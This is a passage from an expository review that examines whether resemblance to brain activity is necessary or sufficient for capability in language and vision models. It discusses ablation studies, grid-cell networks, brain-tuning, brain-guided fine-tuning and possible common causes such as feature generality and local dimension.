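| Causal effect | 42.6 points | 12.5% |
| Concept score | 20.7 points | 19.5% |
| Similarity to human EEG | 12.8 points | 24.5% |

The causal ranking had a built-in advantage because the researchers chose those heads for their effect on this task. It indicates how much damage a well-aimed ablation can do. Comparing the brain-like heads with random ones is more relevant to necessity. Over the first 30 per cent of heads removed, losing brain-like heads did more harm than losing random heads in 15 of the 17 models. The brain-like heads were therefore of some use, but brain-likeness is a poor guide to which heads solve the task.

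Across all the heads in a model, brain score and causal effect were almost uncorrelated. The average correlation was 0.017, and no model exceeded 0.077. These are rank correlations, which are less informative than the ablations because they weight every head equally, although most heads have almost no effect on the answer and their order is largely noise. In Llama-3.1-70B, the fast and full versions of the causal measure agreed on 95 per cent of the top 20 heads, but their rank correlation over all 5,120 heads was only 0.60. The same noise will make the causal measure's rank correlation with anything else, including brain score, too low.

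Some heads in these models behaved like people without helping the models much. Among the most brain-like heads, Pinier and colleagues found a group they call novelty heads, which attended to the symbol that appears only once, such as the B in AAABAAA. In all 17 models, the attention of the heads most like this group correlated with where people looked, with an average correlation of 0.37.

Removing novelty heads generally did less harm than removing random ones. Llama-3.1-70B's accuracy fell from 71.5 per cent to 63.5 per cent when 800 novelty heads were removed, but typically to below 50 per cent when 800 random heads were removed. Pinier and colleagues suggest that the novelty heads' attention may be a by-product of architecture and training. An attention head has to spread its attention over the available tokens even when its output makes little difference.

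Another group, the repetition heads, attended to symbols that recur. Removing them lowered accuracy by up to 11.2 points more than removing random heads. In Llama-3.1-70B, silencing 130 repetition heads lowered accuracy by 5.5 points but left the measured representation of the pattern intact. A classifier could still identify the pattern perfectly from later heads.

The experiment provides limited evidence about brain-likeness in general. The human data consist of one averaged EEG signal and 28 pairs of patterns, and the signal may reflect how people inspected the icons more than how they reasoned. The random controls matched the number of heads but not their layers, so part of any difference may come from which layers the heads were in. One of the smallest models answered only 25 per cent of questions correctly before any ablation, so its accuracy had little room to fall.

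Other heads may also have compensated for the removed ones. Ranking individual heads can't show whether the ablated models were any less brain-like as a whole.

### Grid cells and navigation

Navigation research has an older example of the same problem. Grid cells are neurons in the entorhinal cortex, which provides input to the hippocampus. As an animal moves around, each grid cell fires at regularly spaced points that form a triangular lattice. One theory is that these cells help animals track their position and plan direct routes.

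In *Vector-based Navigation using Grid-like Representations in Artificial Agents* (2018), Banino, Barry and colleagues at DeepMind trained a network on path integration, keeping track of position from one's own movements. About a quarter of the 512 units in one layer came to resemble grid cells, and the proportion was similar in 100 repetitions. These units appeared only when the researchers used regularization, in particular dropout, which randomly silenced half of the layer at each step.

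The team then built this network into an agent that learned to find hidden goals in a virtual arena. The agent stored the layer's activity whenever it reached a goal and used that record to find its way back. Silencing the most grid-like units in the record gave an average score of 126.1, compared with 152.5 after silencing units that weren't grid-like. The trained agent therefore relied on its grid-like units to some extent, but could still reach goals without the most grid-like ones.

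In *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience* (2022), Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete trained more than 11,000 networks on path integration, varying the architecture, the training method and how the network reported its position. Most learned to locate themselves to within 10 centimetres in an arena 2.2 metres wide, but few had even one unit that passed the test for grid-likeness.

Whether grid cells emerged depended on how the networks encoded position in their output. Networks that output plain coordinates didn't develop them, and the clearest grids came from a code in which each unit responds to one location and is suppressed in a ring around it. Schaeffer and colleagues concentrated their search on settings known to favour grid cells, so an unbiased sample would probably have contained even fewer networks with them.

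Grid cells are not "necessary at the end" for path integration, because these networks do it well without them. This is compatible with the lesion result, since Banino and colleagues tested an agent that had learned to use its grid-like units, while most of Schaeffer and colleagues' networks had learned a different solution from the start. The two teams also measured different abilities, so the later study doesn't show that an agent could find hidden goals equally well without grid-like units.

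Resemblance to brain cells can also be a poor guide to which units matter within a single network. In *Coherently remapping toroidal cells but not Grid cells are responsible for path integration*, Schøyen, Pettersen and colleagues (2023) removed different kinds of unit from a trained network. Path integration depended on units that resembled band cells, which fire in stripes, while the units with high grid scores weren't crucial.

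*Learning place cells and remapping by decoding the cognitive map* describes another network that path-integrates without grid cells. The researchers caution that grid cells may still support path integration in animals. The network's success without grid cells doesn't show that brains path-integrate without them.

### How all these results can hold

Pinier and colleagues argue that their findings need not conflict with the retraining study or the language-unit ablations, since the three teams selected different things, intervened differently and tested different abilities. To see how the results could fit together, suppose a network has 100 heads, of which 10 do the task, 30 resemble the brain, and four are in both groups.

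- Removing the 30 brain-like heads takes out four of the 10 working heads. Removing 30 heads at random takes out three on average, so the brain-like set does slightly more harm.
- Removing the 10 working heads stops the task completely, although it involves a third as many heads.
- Retraining the network against brain data targets the information in the four shared heads, including any copies elsewhere in the network. It can therefore cause losses that removing individual heads would not.

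The correlation between brain-likeness and task performance in this network is only 0.07. One possible explanation is that brains and models share some information that the model needs, but the brain score also counts many features that the model can do without. Removing units selected for their response to sentences would then cause severe damage simply because those units process language.

This explanation concerns what finished models use. It doesn't test the stepping-stone hypothesis, because all three teams that worked on language models intervened after the models had learned their abilities. Merlin and Toneva, for instance, took models that had already been through their main training and retrained them with five passes through a chapter or a set of stories. The losses caused by these interventions don't show that brain-likeness was needed for learning, since a different model might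 have acquired the same abilities another way, as most of the path-integration networks did without grid cells.

The training history of Pythia-1.4B gives limited evidence about whether a model relies on brain-like features earlier in training. Pinier and colleagues followed a set of novelty-like attention heads through 19 of the model's checkpoints. The heads' attention grew closer to its final form, and their measured contribution to predicting repeated sequences also grew but stayed below the researchers' reference thresholds. At the end of training, removing the 32 heads most like the novelty group lowered accuracy on the pattern task from 42.5 to 39.5 per cent. This counts against one human-like pattern of attention as a stepping stone for those tasks, though the heads might have helped the model learn something the researchers didn't measure.

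A useful next experiment would give a misaligned model much more ordinary training on new text while keeping the brain penalty on. If its linguistic scores recovered while its brain score stayed low, the model could relearn those abilities without brain-likeness. It would still be building on what it had learned while it was brain-like, so the early-block test is needed to find out whether a network can acquire the abilities without ever becoming brain-like. That test keeps the brain score low from the point in training where it usually starts to rise.

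## Testing sufficiency: brain-like models without the capability, and training on brain data

Sufficiency could mean that every brain-like model is capable, or that making a model more brain-like makes it more capable. A single brain-like but incapable model is enough to refute the first claim, but testing the second takes an experiment. The first can be false even if the second is true of some models, because brain-like representations might help only models that already have everything else they need.

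### Untrained networks score well without any skill

AlKhamissi and colleagues found that untrained language models, whose weights are random, had about half the brain score of trained ones, even when the test used topics that the regression had never seen. The untrained models performed at chance on benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning.

To find the source of the score, the researchers compared small random networks of several designs. Networks that combined information from all the tokens in a text matched the brain better than networks that used only the last token, even when they simply averaged the tokens. Within a single transformer block, attention combined with a signal for each token's position gave the best match.

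A random network of this kind has information about sentence length and position. Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues had already found that these features account for untrained models' scores on one dataset, so the match may have little to do with language.

The untrained models did score above chance on grammar, which AlKhamissi and colleagues see as a parallel to the models' brain scores. But sentence length may explain the result. BLiMP tests which of two sentences a model assigns a higher probability. An untrained model gives every token roughly the same probability, so it will tend to assign a higher probability to the sentence with fewer tokens. A slight difference in length between correct and incorrect sentences could therefore lift its score above chance.

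In vision, Atlas Kazemian, Eric Elmoznino and Michael Bonner gave untrained convolutional networks a very large final layer and used regression to predict brain recordings from it. According to ScienceBlog's *Brain-Like AI Emerges Without Training Data in New Study*, some of these networks rivalled AlexNet, an early trained image classifier, at predicting activity in monkey inferior temporal cortex. In people, the best ones came close to AlexNet in early visual cortex and reached about 70 per cent of its performance in higher areas.

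The large final layer can't be the whole explanation, because untrained transformers and fully connected networks of the same width did much worse. The convolutional networks also did worse when the researchers removed the nonlinear steps or scrambled the pixels so that each filter sampled scattered points instead of a patch of the picture.

However, a linear classifier fitted to these features from the best untrained network was far less accurate than the trained AlexNet at sorting photographs into scene categories. The brain comparison also used a linear readout, so the features contained much of the information required to predict visual cortex activity linearly, but not the information required to classify scenes that way.

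### Is half a brain score enough to count as brain-like?

A defender of sufficiency can reply that these networks are only partly brain-like. This is a fair point, and "half the score" makes the networks sound more brain-like than they are. Linear predictivity is a correlation, so half the score corresponds to a quarter of the variance. Suppose that sentence length and position produce a quarter of the predictable variation in a brain region, and that meaning and grammar produce the rest. A model that represents only length and position would then have a normalized score of

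$$\sqrt{0.25}=0.5$$

It would reach half the noise ceiling without representing anything about what the sentence says.

Training also makes a clear difference in vision. In *Diverse Deep Neural Networks All Predict Human IT Well*, Storrs, Kietzmann and colleagues compared nine architectures with human brain responses to 62 pictures of objects. Trained networks accounted for 57 per cent more of the explainable variance than untrained ones, so untrained networks reached about 64 per cent of the trained level. A threshold for "brain-like" could reasonably lie between these two levels.

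But a defender can't keep raising the threshold whenever an incapable model passes it, because "brain-like" would then just mean "capable". A more direct test, which needs no threshold, is to look for a model that matches a capable model's brain score but lacks its abilities.

### Eight categories gave the same brain score as 1,000

In *Extremely coarse learning objectives induce human-aligned representations in AI vision models*, Mehta and Bonner (2026) came close to providing a brain-like model without the capability. They trained image classifiers on 2 to 64 very broad categories and compared them with copies trained on ImageNet's usual 1,000.

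To create the broad categories, they recorded how an already trained network responded to the ImageNet photographs and found the directions along which its activity varied most. They then split the photographs in half along each direction. Three splits produce 2³ = 8 categories, so each label carries three bits, compared with about ten for the standard labels. They trained the new networks from random weights, using only the photographs and these labels.

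Networks trained on as few as eight categories were at least as similar to monkey IT and to higher visual areas in people as networks trained on 1,000 categories. Mehta and Bonner measured this with RSA, using separate images to choose each network's layer, and found similar trends with regression. The pattern also held for three newer architectures.

The labels could have reflected finer distinctions that the trained network had learned, so Mehta and Bonner also made eight categories by hand by combining three distinctions: natural or artificial, small or large, and indoor or outdoor. Networks trained on these categories were about as similar to the human visual areas as networks trained on 1,000 categories.

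An eight-category network can't name a breed of dog. Someone who knew only its label for a photograph could pick the right one of 1,000 equally common categories at most 0.8 per cent of the time. But the network's internal features probably distinguish many more than eight kinds of object, so a fair test would fit the same 1,000-way classifier to the features of both networks. Mehta and Bonner expect a difference, since they write that fine-grained recognition requires learning beyond a handful of broad distinctions.

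Their result also complicates the contravariance principle, the idea that networks develop brain-like representations because hard tasks have few solutions. Sorting photographs into eight groups should allow many more solutions than sorting them into 1,000, yet networks trained on eight groups became just as brain-like. This is compatible with the principle, but the principle can't explain it. The kind of category seems to matter more than the number. When Mehta and Bonner based the categories on raw pixel values, which mostly reflect properties such as brightness and contrast, the trained networks were less brain-like than untrained ones.

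Language models can also reach a high brain score with little training. In 2024, Hosseini and colleagues reported that models trained on about 100 million words, an amount a child might encounter, came close to the highest brain score reached with more training. Current models learn from tens of thousands of times as much text, and most of their abilities depend on it. However, AlKhamissi and colleagues point out that the study used only two models, four checkpoints and one dataset, the one on which random splits inflate scores.

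A higher brain score doesn't guarantee better word prediction either. *Training language models to summarize narratives improves brain alignment* (2022) reports that four language models became more brain-like after training on book summaries, but only one of them also got better at predicting text. Two of the original models predicted text significantly better than their retrained versions but did not match any language region better. The paper attributes the higher brain scores to a deeper understanding of the text, which would mean that here the capability made the models more brain-like.

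A defender might then make a weaker claim, that a brain-like network learns well even if it can't do anything yet. *Cognitive Neural Architecture Search Reveals Hierarchical Entailment* offers some support. It describes an automated search for convolutional designs that match the brain with random weights. The winning designs had higher brain scores than trained classifiers, and those selected for later visual areas became competitive classifiers after ordinary training. But this doesn't show that they learn better or faster than less brain-like designs. Researchers would still have to train equally large designs with low brain scores and show that they learn more slowly.

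### How brain-tuning works, and what else could produce its gains

To find out whether more brain-likeness produces more capability, researchers have to add it. Brain-tuning does this by training a model further to predict brain recordings. In its basic form, it minimises

$$\sum_i\lVert y_i-W f_\theta(x_i)\rVert^2$$

where *x<sub>i</sub>* is a stretch of speech or text, *y<sub>i</sub>* is the brain's response to it, *f<sub>θ</sub>* is the model with weights *θ*, and *W* translates the model's activity into predicted brain activity. An ordinary brain score involves fitting only *W*. Brain-tuning also changes *θ*, so the model itself becomes easier to map onto the brain. The researcher then discards *W* and tests the model on other tasks.

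At least three things other than brain-likeness could explain a better result on those tasks, and each requires a different control.

| Other explanation | Control |
|---|---|
| The model learned from the additional stories | Train a copy on the same stories without brain data |
| Any additional target would have kept the model from overfitting (regularisation) | Train a copy to predict recordings shifted in time |
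| The recordings supplied information about meaning that is available elsewhere | Train a copy on word labels, or to imitate another network |

The last explanation is the hardest to exclude, as it was in the retraining experiments. A model may benefit from the information about meaning in the recordings even if organising that information the way a brain does provides no advantage.

### Speech models gained some meaning

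In 2019, Schwartz and colleagues tuned BERT, a text model, on brain recordings of people reading a chapter of a book. Speech models are a promising case for this kind of brain-tuning because many learn mainly from sound and may represent meaning poorly. In *Improving Semantic Understanding in Speech Language Models via Brain-tuning*, Moussa, Klakow and Toneva (2024) brain-tuned three families of speech models and found that this improved the models' understanding of meaning.

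The follow-up, *Brain-tuning Improves Generalizability and Efficiency of Brain Alignment in Speech Models* (2025), describes training on several people's recordings at once. This cut the fMRI data needed by a factor of five and raised brain scores by up to 50 per cent, including on new brain datasets. The tuned models again did better on tasks that involve meaning, but the 50 per cent figure measures only how much more brain-like they became, not how much they improved at anything else.

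These gains are good evidence that a speech model can learn something useful from brain recordings. They are weaker evidence that brain-likeness itself is valuable, because written transcripts contain the same meanings with far less noise. The relevant comparison is with a speech model trained on transcripts of the same stories or on the activity of a text model. If that model improves as much, the brain recordings only supplied information about words that is easier to get from text.

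The evidence on text models is mixed. The brain-tuned models in *When Language Models Lose Their Mind* beat their controls on linguistic tests, although the controls had been adversarially trained. *Inducing human like biases in moral reasoning LMs*, a LessWrong forum post, reports inconclusive results from an attempt to improve moral reasoning with fMRI data. In that project, models without fine-tuning had slightly higher brain scores than the fine-tuned ones, but the difference was within the margin of error, so there is no sign that the tuning made the models more brain-like.

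### Guiding a model's reasoning with fMRI

*Beyond representational alignment with brain-guided language models for robust reasoning* (Xiao, Du and Lin, 2026) used brain data to improve logical deduction in language models. The fMRI recordings came from ten people who solved 70 short problems, mostly with made-up words. In one, participants were told that all blons are pink, all pink things are young and Ken is a blon, and they judged whether Ken is pink. Half the problems involved group membership, like this one, and the other half involved rankings, such as who is slower than whom.

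The ten language models, with 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters, reached about 76 per cent of the noise ceiling in brain regions associated with deduction, but only about 27 per cent within each type of problem. Most of the overall match therefore came from distinguishing the two types, which doesn't require solving the problems. Since the noise ceilings were between 0.26 and 0.30, the match within a type corresponds to a raw correlation of about 0.08.

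The researchers fitted a regression from each model's activity to each participant's brain activity, then used it in reverse. If *r* is the model's activity for a problem and *v* is the participant's brain activity, and similarity is the dot product of *Wr* and *v*, then the direction that increases similarity fastest is

$$\nabla_r\left[(Wr)\cdot v\right]=W^{\top}v$$

This is the participant's brain pattern translated into the model's units. Xiao and colleagues used other measures of similarity, such as the cosine, but the idea is the same.

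The researchers first shifted the models' activity in these directions while the models were answering. The shifts corrected every wrong answer in the six models tested. This is less remarkable than it sounds, because there were only two possible answers and the procedure tried different participants' directions until the answer was right. Still, real brain signals corrected more answers than random signals when the researchers allowed only small shifts. An average of the successful directions also helped four of the six models with new problems, where the procedure could not check the answer.

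Fine-tuning is a better test of capability because it changes the model before it sees the test problems. Xiao and colleagues combined ordinary training on the correct answers with a reward for similarity to brain activity:

$$\mathcal L=\text{error on the answers}-\lambda\,\sum_{q,l}\operatorname{mean}_p\,\operatorname{Sim}\left(W_{p,l}\,r_{q,l},\,v_{p,q}\right)$$

Here *q* indexes the problems that the model got wrong, *l* its middle layers, and *p* the participants who got the problem right. The comparison model was trained on the same problems and answers but with *λ* = 0, so additional training can't explain the difference.

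Brain guidance raised accuracy on new problems by an average of 2.2 percentage points across the ten models, with gains ranging from 0.5 to 6.4. The paper also reports a gain of up to 13 points, but that is a worse guide to what the method can do than the average, because it compares the best of five runs with and without brain data, for one model on one other type of deduction.

The recordings may have helped partly by revealing the answers. Participants pressed one of two buttons to respond, and the deduction regions included the precentral gyrus, which contains the primary motor cortex. Brain activity there could indicate which button a person pressed, giving the model's middle layers information about the answer that ordinary training provides only at the output. Xiao and colleagues found that real fMRI targets worked better than targets based on the answer labels, which makes this explanation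 less likely but doesn't rule it out.

Brain guidance also has simpler alternatives. Seventy problems are very few, and the researchers generated another 1,600 of the same kind, with answers, to test the models. They could have generated more for training just as easily. Until someone measures how many additional problems produce the same 2.2-point gain, we can't tell whether the fMRI data were worth collecting. Choosing a better model improves accuracy far more. Before any fine-tuning, accuracy on the original problems ranged from 71.4 per cent for Llama2-7B to 97.1 per cent for Llama3.3-70B.

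The study is also only an indirect test of sufficiency. Its training objective rewards similarity on problems the model gets wrong and people get right. Xiao and colleagues note that this doesn't necessarily raise the model's overall brain score, so a gain in accuracy doesn't show that a generally more brain-like model reasons better.

### Building the brain's networks into a model

Brain-MoE uses brain data to organise a model instead of training it to imitate brain activity. Zhang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *The Platonic brain bridge hypothesis*, added seven small modules, called experts, to three models that process video, sound and text. Each expert corresponds to one of seven large networks in the human cortex, such as the visual network or the default mode network. With the original model frozen, the new activity at each point is

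$$h'=\text{base}(h)+4\sum_{k=1}^{7}g_k\,B_kA_k\,h$$

*A<sub>k</sub>* compresses the model's activity *h* to four numbers and *B<sub>k</sub>* expands them again. The weights *g<sub>k</sub>* add up to 1 and determine how much each expert contributes. They depend partly on a prediction of how strongly each brain network would respond to the same input.

The team took fMRI recordings of four people watching the sitcom *Friends*, divided the episodes into eight-second clips and labelled each clip with the brain network that was most engaged. Another AI model then wrote a multiple-choice question about each clip, aimed at the abilities associated with that network. In the first of two training stages, each expert trained only on its own network's questions. In the second, the researchers froze every *A<sub>k</sub>* and trained the rest of the module on part of a public benchmark, keeping other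 questions for the test.

Accuracy rose in all 15 pairings of three models with five benchmarks, but the size of the gain depends on the comparison.

| Comparison | Advantage in percentage points | What differs |
|---|---|---|
| Brain-MoE against the original model, on public benchmarks | 6.42 on average | Added parameters, both training stages and the brain signal |
| Brain-MoE against random experts, on public benchmarks | 3.26 on average | Stage one and the brain signal |
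| Real against rotated brain map, on the *Friends* questions | 0.72 to 2.12 | Only the match between brain networks and experts |

The random experts had the same number of parameters and the same stage-two training, so these two factors account for about half of the 6.42 points. Brain-MoE did better than the random experts in 14 of the 15 pairs and matched them in the other.

But the random experts skipped stage one, so they were never trained on the *Friends* questions. The remaining 3.26 points could come from that training, or from knowledge in the questions that came from the model that wrote them. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison can't separate the effect of the brain's division into networks from that of additional training. They suggest training experts on the same questions grouped at random or by type of thinking.

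In five of the pairs, the researchers also gave the brain-trained experts a shuffled brain signal. These experts still beat random experts with a shuffled signal by 1.93 to 7.31 points, so most of the advantage did not depend on predicting the brain's response to each input. Restoring the real signal added little on most benchmarks.

The rotated brain map is the cleanest control, because the real and rotated versions had the same experts and questions and differed only in which expert the training steered each question towards. The real map did better in all three models, though the difference was not significant in one. In another, it beat all 20 random maps the researchers tried, which would happen by chance about one time in 21. The brain's organisation may therefore have contributed a point or two. However, this comparison used the same questions for training and testing, so it doesn't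 show that the real map helps with anything new.

The study provides little evidence that more brain-like models are more capable. Across seven models, brain score and performance on three benchmarks correlated at only 0.29, which is far from significant with so few models. Their brain scores also covered a narrow range, from 0.337 to 0.381. In a separate test on three models, the researchers silenced the features that best predicted brain activity. This lowered one model's benchmark score by about 9 points more than silencing equally active control features did, but made almost no extra difference in the other two.

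### Training on people's judgements

People's judgements are much easier to collect than brain recordings. In a 2025 *Nature* paper, Muttenthaler and colleagues trained a teacher model to imitate people's judgements of which objects are alike, then used it to reshape the representations of other vision models that were already capable. The reshaped models agreed better with people, generalised better, and performed better on unfamiliar kinds of images.

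This is some of the best evidence that human-like structure can improve a capable model, but it concerns behaviour, and agreement with people's choices doesn't guarantee a higher brain score. The judgements also contain information about categories, such as that a gorilla is more like a dog than an engine. The models may have benefited from that information without needing to represent it in a specifically human way.

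Mehta and Bonner's eight-category networks make this more plausible. The networks were never trained on human judgements, yet they agreed with those judgements better than any pretrained model in the comparison, including much larger ones such as CLIP and DINOv3. These judgements came from 4.7 million choices in which people picked the odd one out of three pictures. An eight-category network trained on only 10,000 photographs, about 1 per cent of the training set, agreed with people better than a 1,000-category network trained on the full set.

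A small network that sorts pictures into eight groups can have human-like similarity and still be less capable than DINOv3, so human-like similarity isn't sufficient for capability, though adding it to a strong model may help. Researchers could test what the human judgements contribute by retraining the models in Muttenthaler's study on eight broad categories instead. If the models generalised just as well, the benefit would come from the broad categories, which don't require brain data or human judgements.

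## Ruling out a common cause

Learning broadly useful features, such as which objects a picture contains or what role a word plays in its sentence, could make a network better at many tasks and also make its activity resemble a brain's. Capability and brain scores would then rise together even if the resemblance itself didn't improve capability. The removal experiments can't rule this out, because retraining a model to predict brain activity badly may also destroy the useful features. Researchers have proposed several common causes, and some have been tested more directly than others.

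### Features that predict the brain also predict German

In *Predictive Coding or Just Feature Discovery?*, Antonello and Huth (2024) argued that broadly useful features in language could explain why models that predict the next word well also match the brain well. This match is often taken to mean that the brain itself must work by predicting words. They collected 97 representations from 14 sources, including tables of word meanings, GPT-2, systems that label parts of speech, and two translation models. Five people listened to about five hours of podcast stories in an fMRI scanner, and the researchers measured how well each representation predicted their brain responses to another story.

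They also scored each representation for generality, meaning how well it predicts the other 96. To stop representations from scoring higher just because they had more units, they compressed the information needed to predict each one into 20 numbers per word. They used those 20 numbers to reconstruct every other representation, then compared the reconstructions in pairs. If A's reconstruction of C was more accurate than B's on 75 per cent of the test samples, A beat B by 3 to 1. A representation's generality is its average result over all these comparisons.

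| Property of the representation | Correlation with brain score |
|---|---|
| Predicts the next word | 0.847 |
| Predicts other representations in general | 0.864 |
| Predicts the features of an English-to-German translation model | 0.780 |

None of the five participants spoke fluent German, so the last correlation can't mean that their brains were translating. Antonello and Huth attribute it to common causes. Predicting brain responses takes many kinds of linguistic information, some of which also help with translation. A correlation between brain scores and a benchmark could arise the same way.

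The result suggests that generality is the common cause but doesn't show it. Generality's correlation with brain score was not significantly higher than next-word prediction's, and many of the 97 representations are layers of the same few models. The researchers also compared the correlations without controlling for the other variables. Controlling for generality would leave a correlation between next-word prediction and brain score of only 0.17 if generality and next-word prediction correlate at 0.95, but 0.52 if they correlate at 0.80.

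A second analysis compared layers within GPT-2, so the training and data were the same for every layer. Next-word prediction improved almost all the way to the last layer, but brain scores peaked at 60 to 80 per cent of the model's depth and then fell sharply. The researchers fitted one regression on the best layer of the small GPT-2 (the ninth of 12), one on the last layer, and one on both. Adding the last layer to the ninth did not explain significantly more variance in the brain's responses, but adding the ninth to the last did.

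The layer that is best at the task is therefore not the most brain-like. This counts against treating brain-likeness as a direct measure of skill, but a defender of the stepping-stone hypothesis could cite it as support. If the last layers build their predictions from brain-like features in the middle layers, those features are a step towards the capability, though in how the network processes an input rather than in how it is trained.

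*Interpreting Brain Responses to Language with Sparse Features from Language Models* (2026) adds support for the general-features account. It describes splitting a model's activity into many features, only a few of which are active at once, and reports that the model's primary, general features, rather than its idiosyncratic ones, predict brain responses. This finding identifies which features the model and the brain share, but doesn't show whether those features make the model capable.

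### What remains after next-word prediction

A narrower explanation is that models resemble brains only because they represent the meanings of individual words and predict the next word well. Merlin and Toneva (2022) tested this in *Language models and brains align due to more than next-word prediction*, before their removal experiments. They used three versions of GPT-2 and fMRI recordings of eight people reading a Harry Potter chapter.

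They changed the models in two ways. Scrambling the order of the words a model reads leaves the individual words intact but damages both its predictions and its information about how words combine. Training a model further on other parts of the chapter improves all of these. The researchers chose a stage of this further training at which scrambling harmed the tuned model's next-word prediction by about as much as it harmed the original's. They then compared how much brain score each model lost:

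$$\text{residual}=(\text{tuned}-\text{tuned, scrambled})-(\text{original}-\text{original, scrambled})$$

Suppose scrambling the text lowers the original model's brain score from 0.10 to 0.07 and the tuned model's from 0.12 to 0.06. The tuned model loses 0.03 more. Word meanings can't explain the difference, because scrambling doesn't change them. Next-word prediction can't explain it either, because it worsened by the same amount in both models.

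The real residual was positive in two language regions, the inferior frontal gyrus and the angular gyrus, in all three models. But the evidence is weak. The frontal result (p = 0.027) was not significant after correction for the number of regions, and the residual shrank as the models got larger. The subtraction also assumes that brain score rises linearly with next-word prediction, but the two correlated at only 0.61 in these models.

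The same study also compared the tuned model on scrambled text with the original model on normal text. The tuned model predicted words better but matched brain activity less well, so better prediction doesn't guarantee a higher brain score.

If the residual is real, models share more with brains than word meanings and predictive skill. Antonello and Huth's explanation remains possible, because many tasks can use information about how words combine. Merlin and Toneva also equalised prediction only while the models were reading. All three models had learned by predicting words, so the training objective may still have produced whatever else they share with the brain.

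### The dimension of a representation

Yu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Local Intrinsic Dimension of Representations Predicts Alignment and Generalization in AI Models*, propose a common cause that researchers can calculate. The local dimension of a representation is the number of directions in which activity varies among similar inputs. If the activity patterns lie along a line, doubling the distance from one of them takes in about twice as many neighbours. If they lie on a surface, it takes in about four times as many. For each input, the researchers estimate it from the distances *d*<sub>1</sub>, *d*<sub>2</sub> and so on to the *K* nearest neighbours:

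$$\text{local dimension}\approx\frac{K-1}{\ln(d_K/d_1)+\ln(d_K/d_2)+\cdots+\ln(d_K/d_{K-1})}$$

With *K* = 3 and neighbours at distances 1, 2 and 4, the estimate is 0.96, close to a line. At distances 2, 3 and 4 it is 2.04, close to a surface. (A real estimate averages over many inputs.)

The researchers compared image classifiers, mostly from a family called ConvNeXt, with fMRI responses in the Natural Scenes Dataset. Networks with a lower local dimension were more accurate on ImageNet, had higher brain scores, and were more similar to the most accurate network in the collection. These relationships weakened when local dimension was estimated over broader neighbourhoods. They also held, somewhat less strongly, across 51 models of four designs. Networks that were larger or trained on more images had a lower local dimension.

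Yu and colleagues conclude that local dimension can explain the links between accuracy, brain-likeness and similarity among networks. Their evidence is correlations between pairs of these quantities, so local dimension could equally be another result of size and training data. In the comparison across designs, they also chose the neighbourhood size that had worked best for each relationship, using 50 neighbours for accuracy and 1,000 for brain scores. A neighbourhood of 1,000 is too large to be called local. An appendix describes the correlation between dimension and brain score as positive in every participant, the opposite of the main result. This is probably a slip, but someone should check it before building on the finding.

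The results for early visual cortex limit how much local dimension could explain. It was related to brain scores in every visual region the researchers tested, but accuracy had no significant relation to brain scores in V1. A property can therefore be related to brain-likeness in a region where brain-likeness has little relation to capability.

An earlier result seems to conflict with this one. Eric Elmoznino and Michael Bonner (2024, cited in *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, 2025) reported that the best network models of visual cortex benefit from high dimensionality. Both findings could be right, because a network's activity could vary in few directions among similar pictures and in many directions overall, just as a crumpled sheet of paper is two-dimensional close up but fills three dimensions. We don't know whether this resolves the conflict, and won't until someone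 calculates both kinds of dimension for the same networks and brain data.

Layer width can also create a link between size and brain score, as the comparison with a fixed number of units showed. Lopez-Cardona and colleagues describe a test by Lin and colleagues that compared trained language models with untrained models of the same design and width. The test counted only the explained variance that training added. On this measure, larger models no longer matched the brain better than smaller ones, and the contribution of training could shrink with size.

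### Photographs, satellite images and cells

The best evidence on data, size and training length comes from an experiment in *Disentangling the Factors of Convergence between Brains and Computer Vision Models* (2025). Raugel, Szafraniec and colleagues trained versions of DINOv3, a vision model that learns from unlabelled images, and varied one factor at a time. They compared the models with fMRI recordings from eight people and magnetoencephalography (MEG) recordings from four.

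To test the effect of data, they trained three copies of a model with 300 million parameters on 10 million images each. They used ordinary photographs for one copy, satellite images for another, and microscope images of cells for the third. All three became more brain-like during training, but the model trained on ordinary photographs finished with the highest brain scores in both V1 and frontal regions.

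Data therefore affects brain-likeness even when the architecture, objective and number of images stay the same. But a common cause must also raise capability, and the researchers did not compare the three models' capabilities. The satellite model may well be the best of the three at analysing satellite images, which would make it more capable at that task despite being less brain-like.

The comparison also favours the model trained on photographs, because the people in the scanner saw photographs. The other two models had to process an unfamiliar kind of picture, which could lower their scores even if they handled the kind of images they were trained on much as a brain would. The models were trained on the same number of images, but 10 million pictures of cells may contain fewer distinct things than 10 million pictures from streets and homes.

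Among models trained on 1.7 billion images, the average correlation with fMRI responses rose only slightly with size, from 0.096 at 21 million parameters to 0.107 at 1.1 billion. The researchers analysed a 7-billion-parameter model separately, and it finished at about 0.09, so either increasing size had stopped helping or the averages are not comparable.

Training length mattered more. The 7-billion-parameter model's score started at 0.03 and reached half its final value about 2 per cent of the way through training. Scores for early visual regions reached their halfway point first and those for frontal regions last, and a region's halfway point correlated at 0.91 with its distance from V1. A capability that takes a long time to learn would therefore seem to come after brain-likeness if the researcher measured V1, but might not if the researcher measured frontal cortex.

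In language models, size and the amount of context are also possible common causes. *Scaling and context steer LLMs along the same computational path* (Raugel, Rapin and colleagues, 2025) compared 17 language models with the brain activity of people listening to ten hours of an audiobook. Early layers best matched early brain responses, and deeper layers later ones. This match in timing depended on the model's size and on how much preceding text it received, both of which also tend to make a model more useful.

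### Do all good networks converge?

If the Platonic Representation Hypothesis is right, networks converge on similar representations as they improve, and their resemblance to brains needs no explanation specific to brains. Lopez-Cardona and colleagues summarise Huh and colleagues' reasons for expecting this convergence. Each new task rules out some representations, so fewer will work for a network that performs many tasks. Networks also tend towards simple solutions, and more so as they get larger. If brains model the same world under similar pressures, any good network will come to resemble them.

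Yu and colleagues' results fit this account, since the networks most similar to the most accurate one also tended to match the brain best in all eight participants. But the claim about networks is now weaker, because *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that width and depth inflate many measures of similarity between networks, just as they can inflate brain scores.

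Their correction shuffles the inputs of one network so that they no longer correspond to the other's, recomputes the whole analysis many times, and finds a threshold τ that chance exceeds only 5 per cent of the time. For a measure with a maximum of 1, the corrected score is

$$s_{\text{corrected}}=\max\left(\frac{s-\tau}{1-\tau},\,0\right)$$

A network with a raw similarity of 0.30 and a threshold of 0.20 would have a corrected score of 0.125. If a much wider network had a raw similarity of 0.40 and a threshold of 0.35, its corrected score would be 0.08, so it would rank below the first network after correction.

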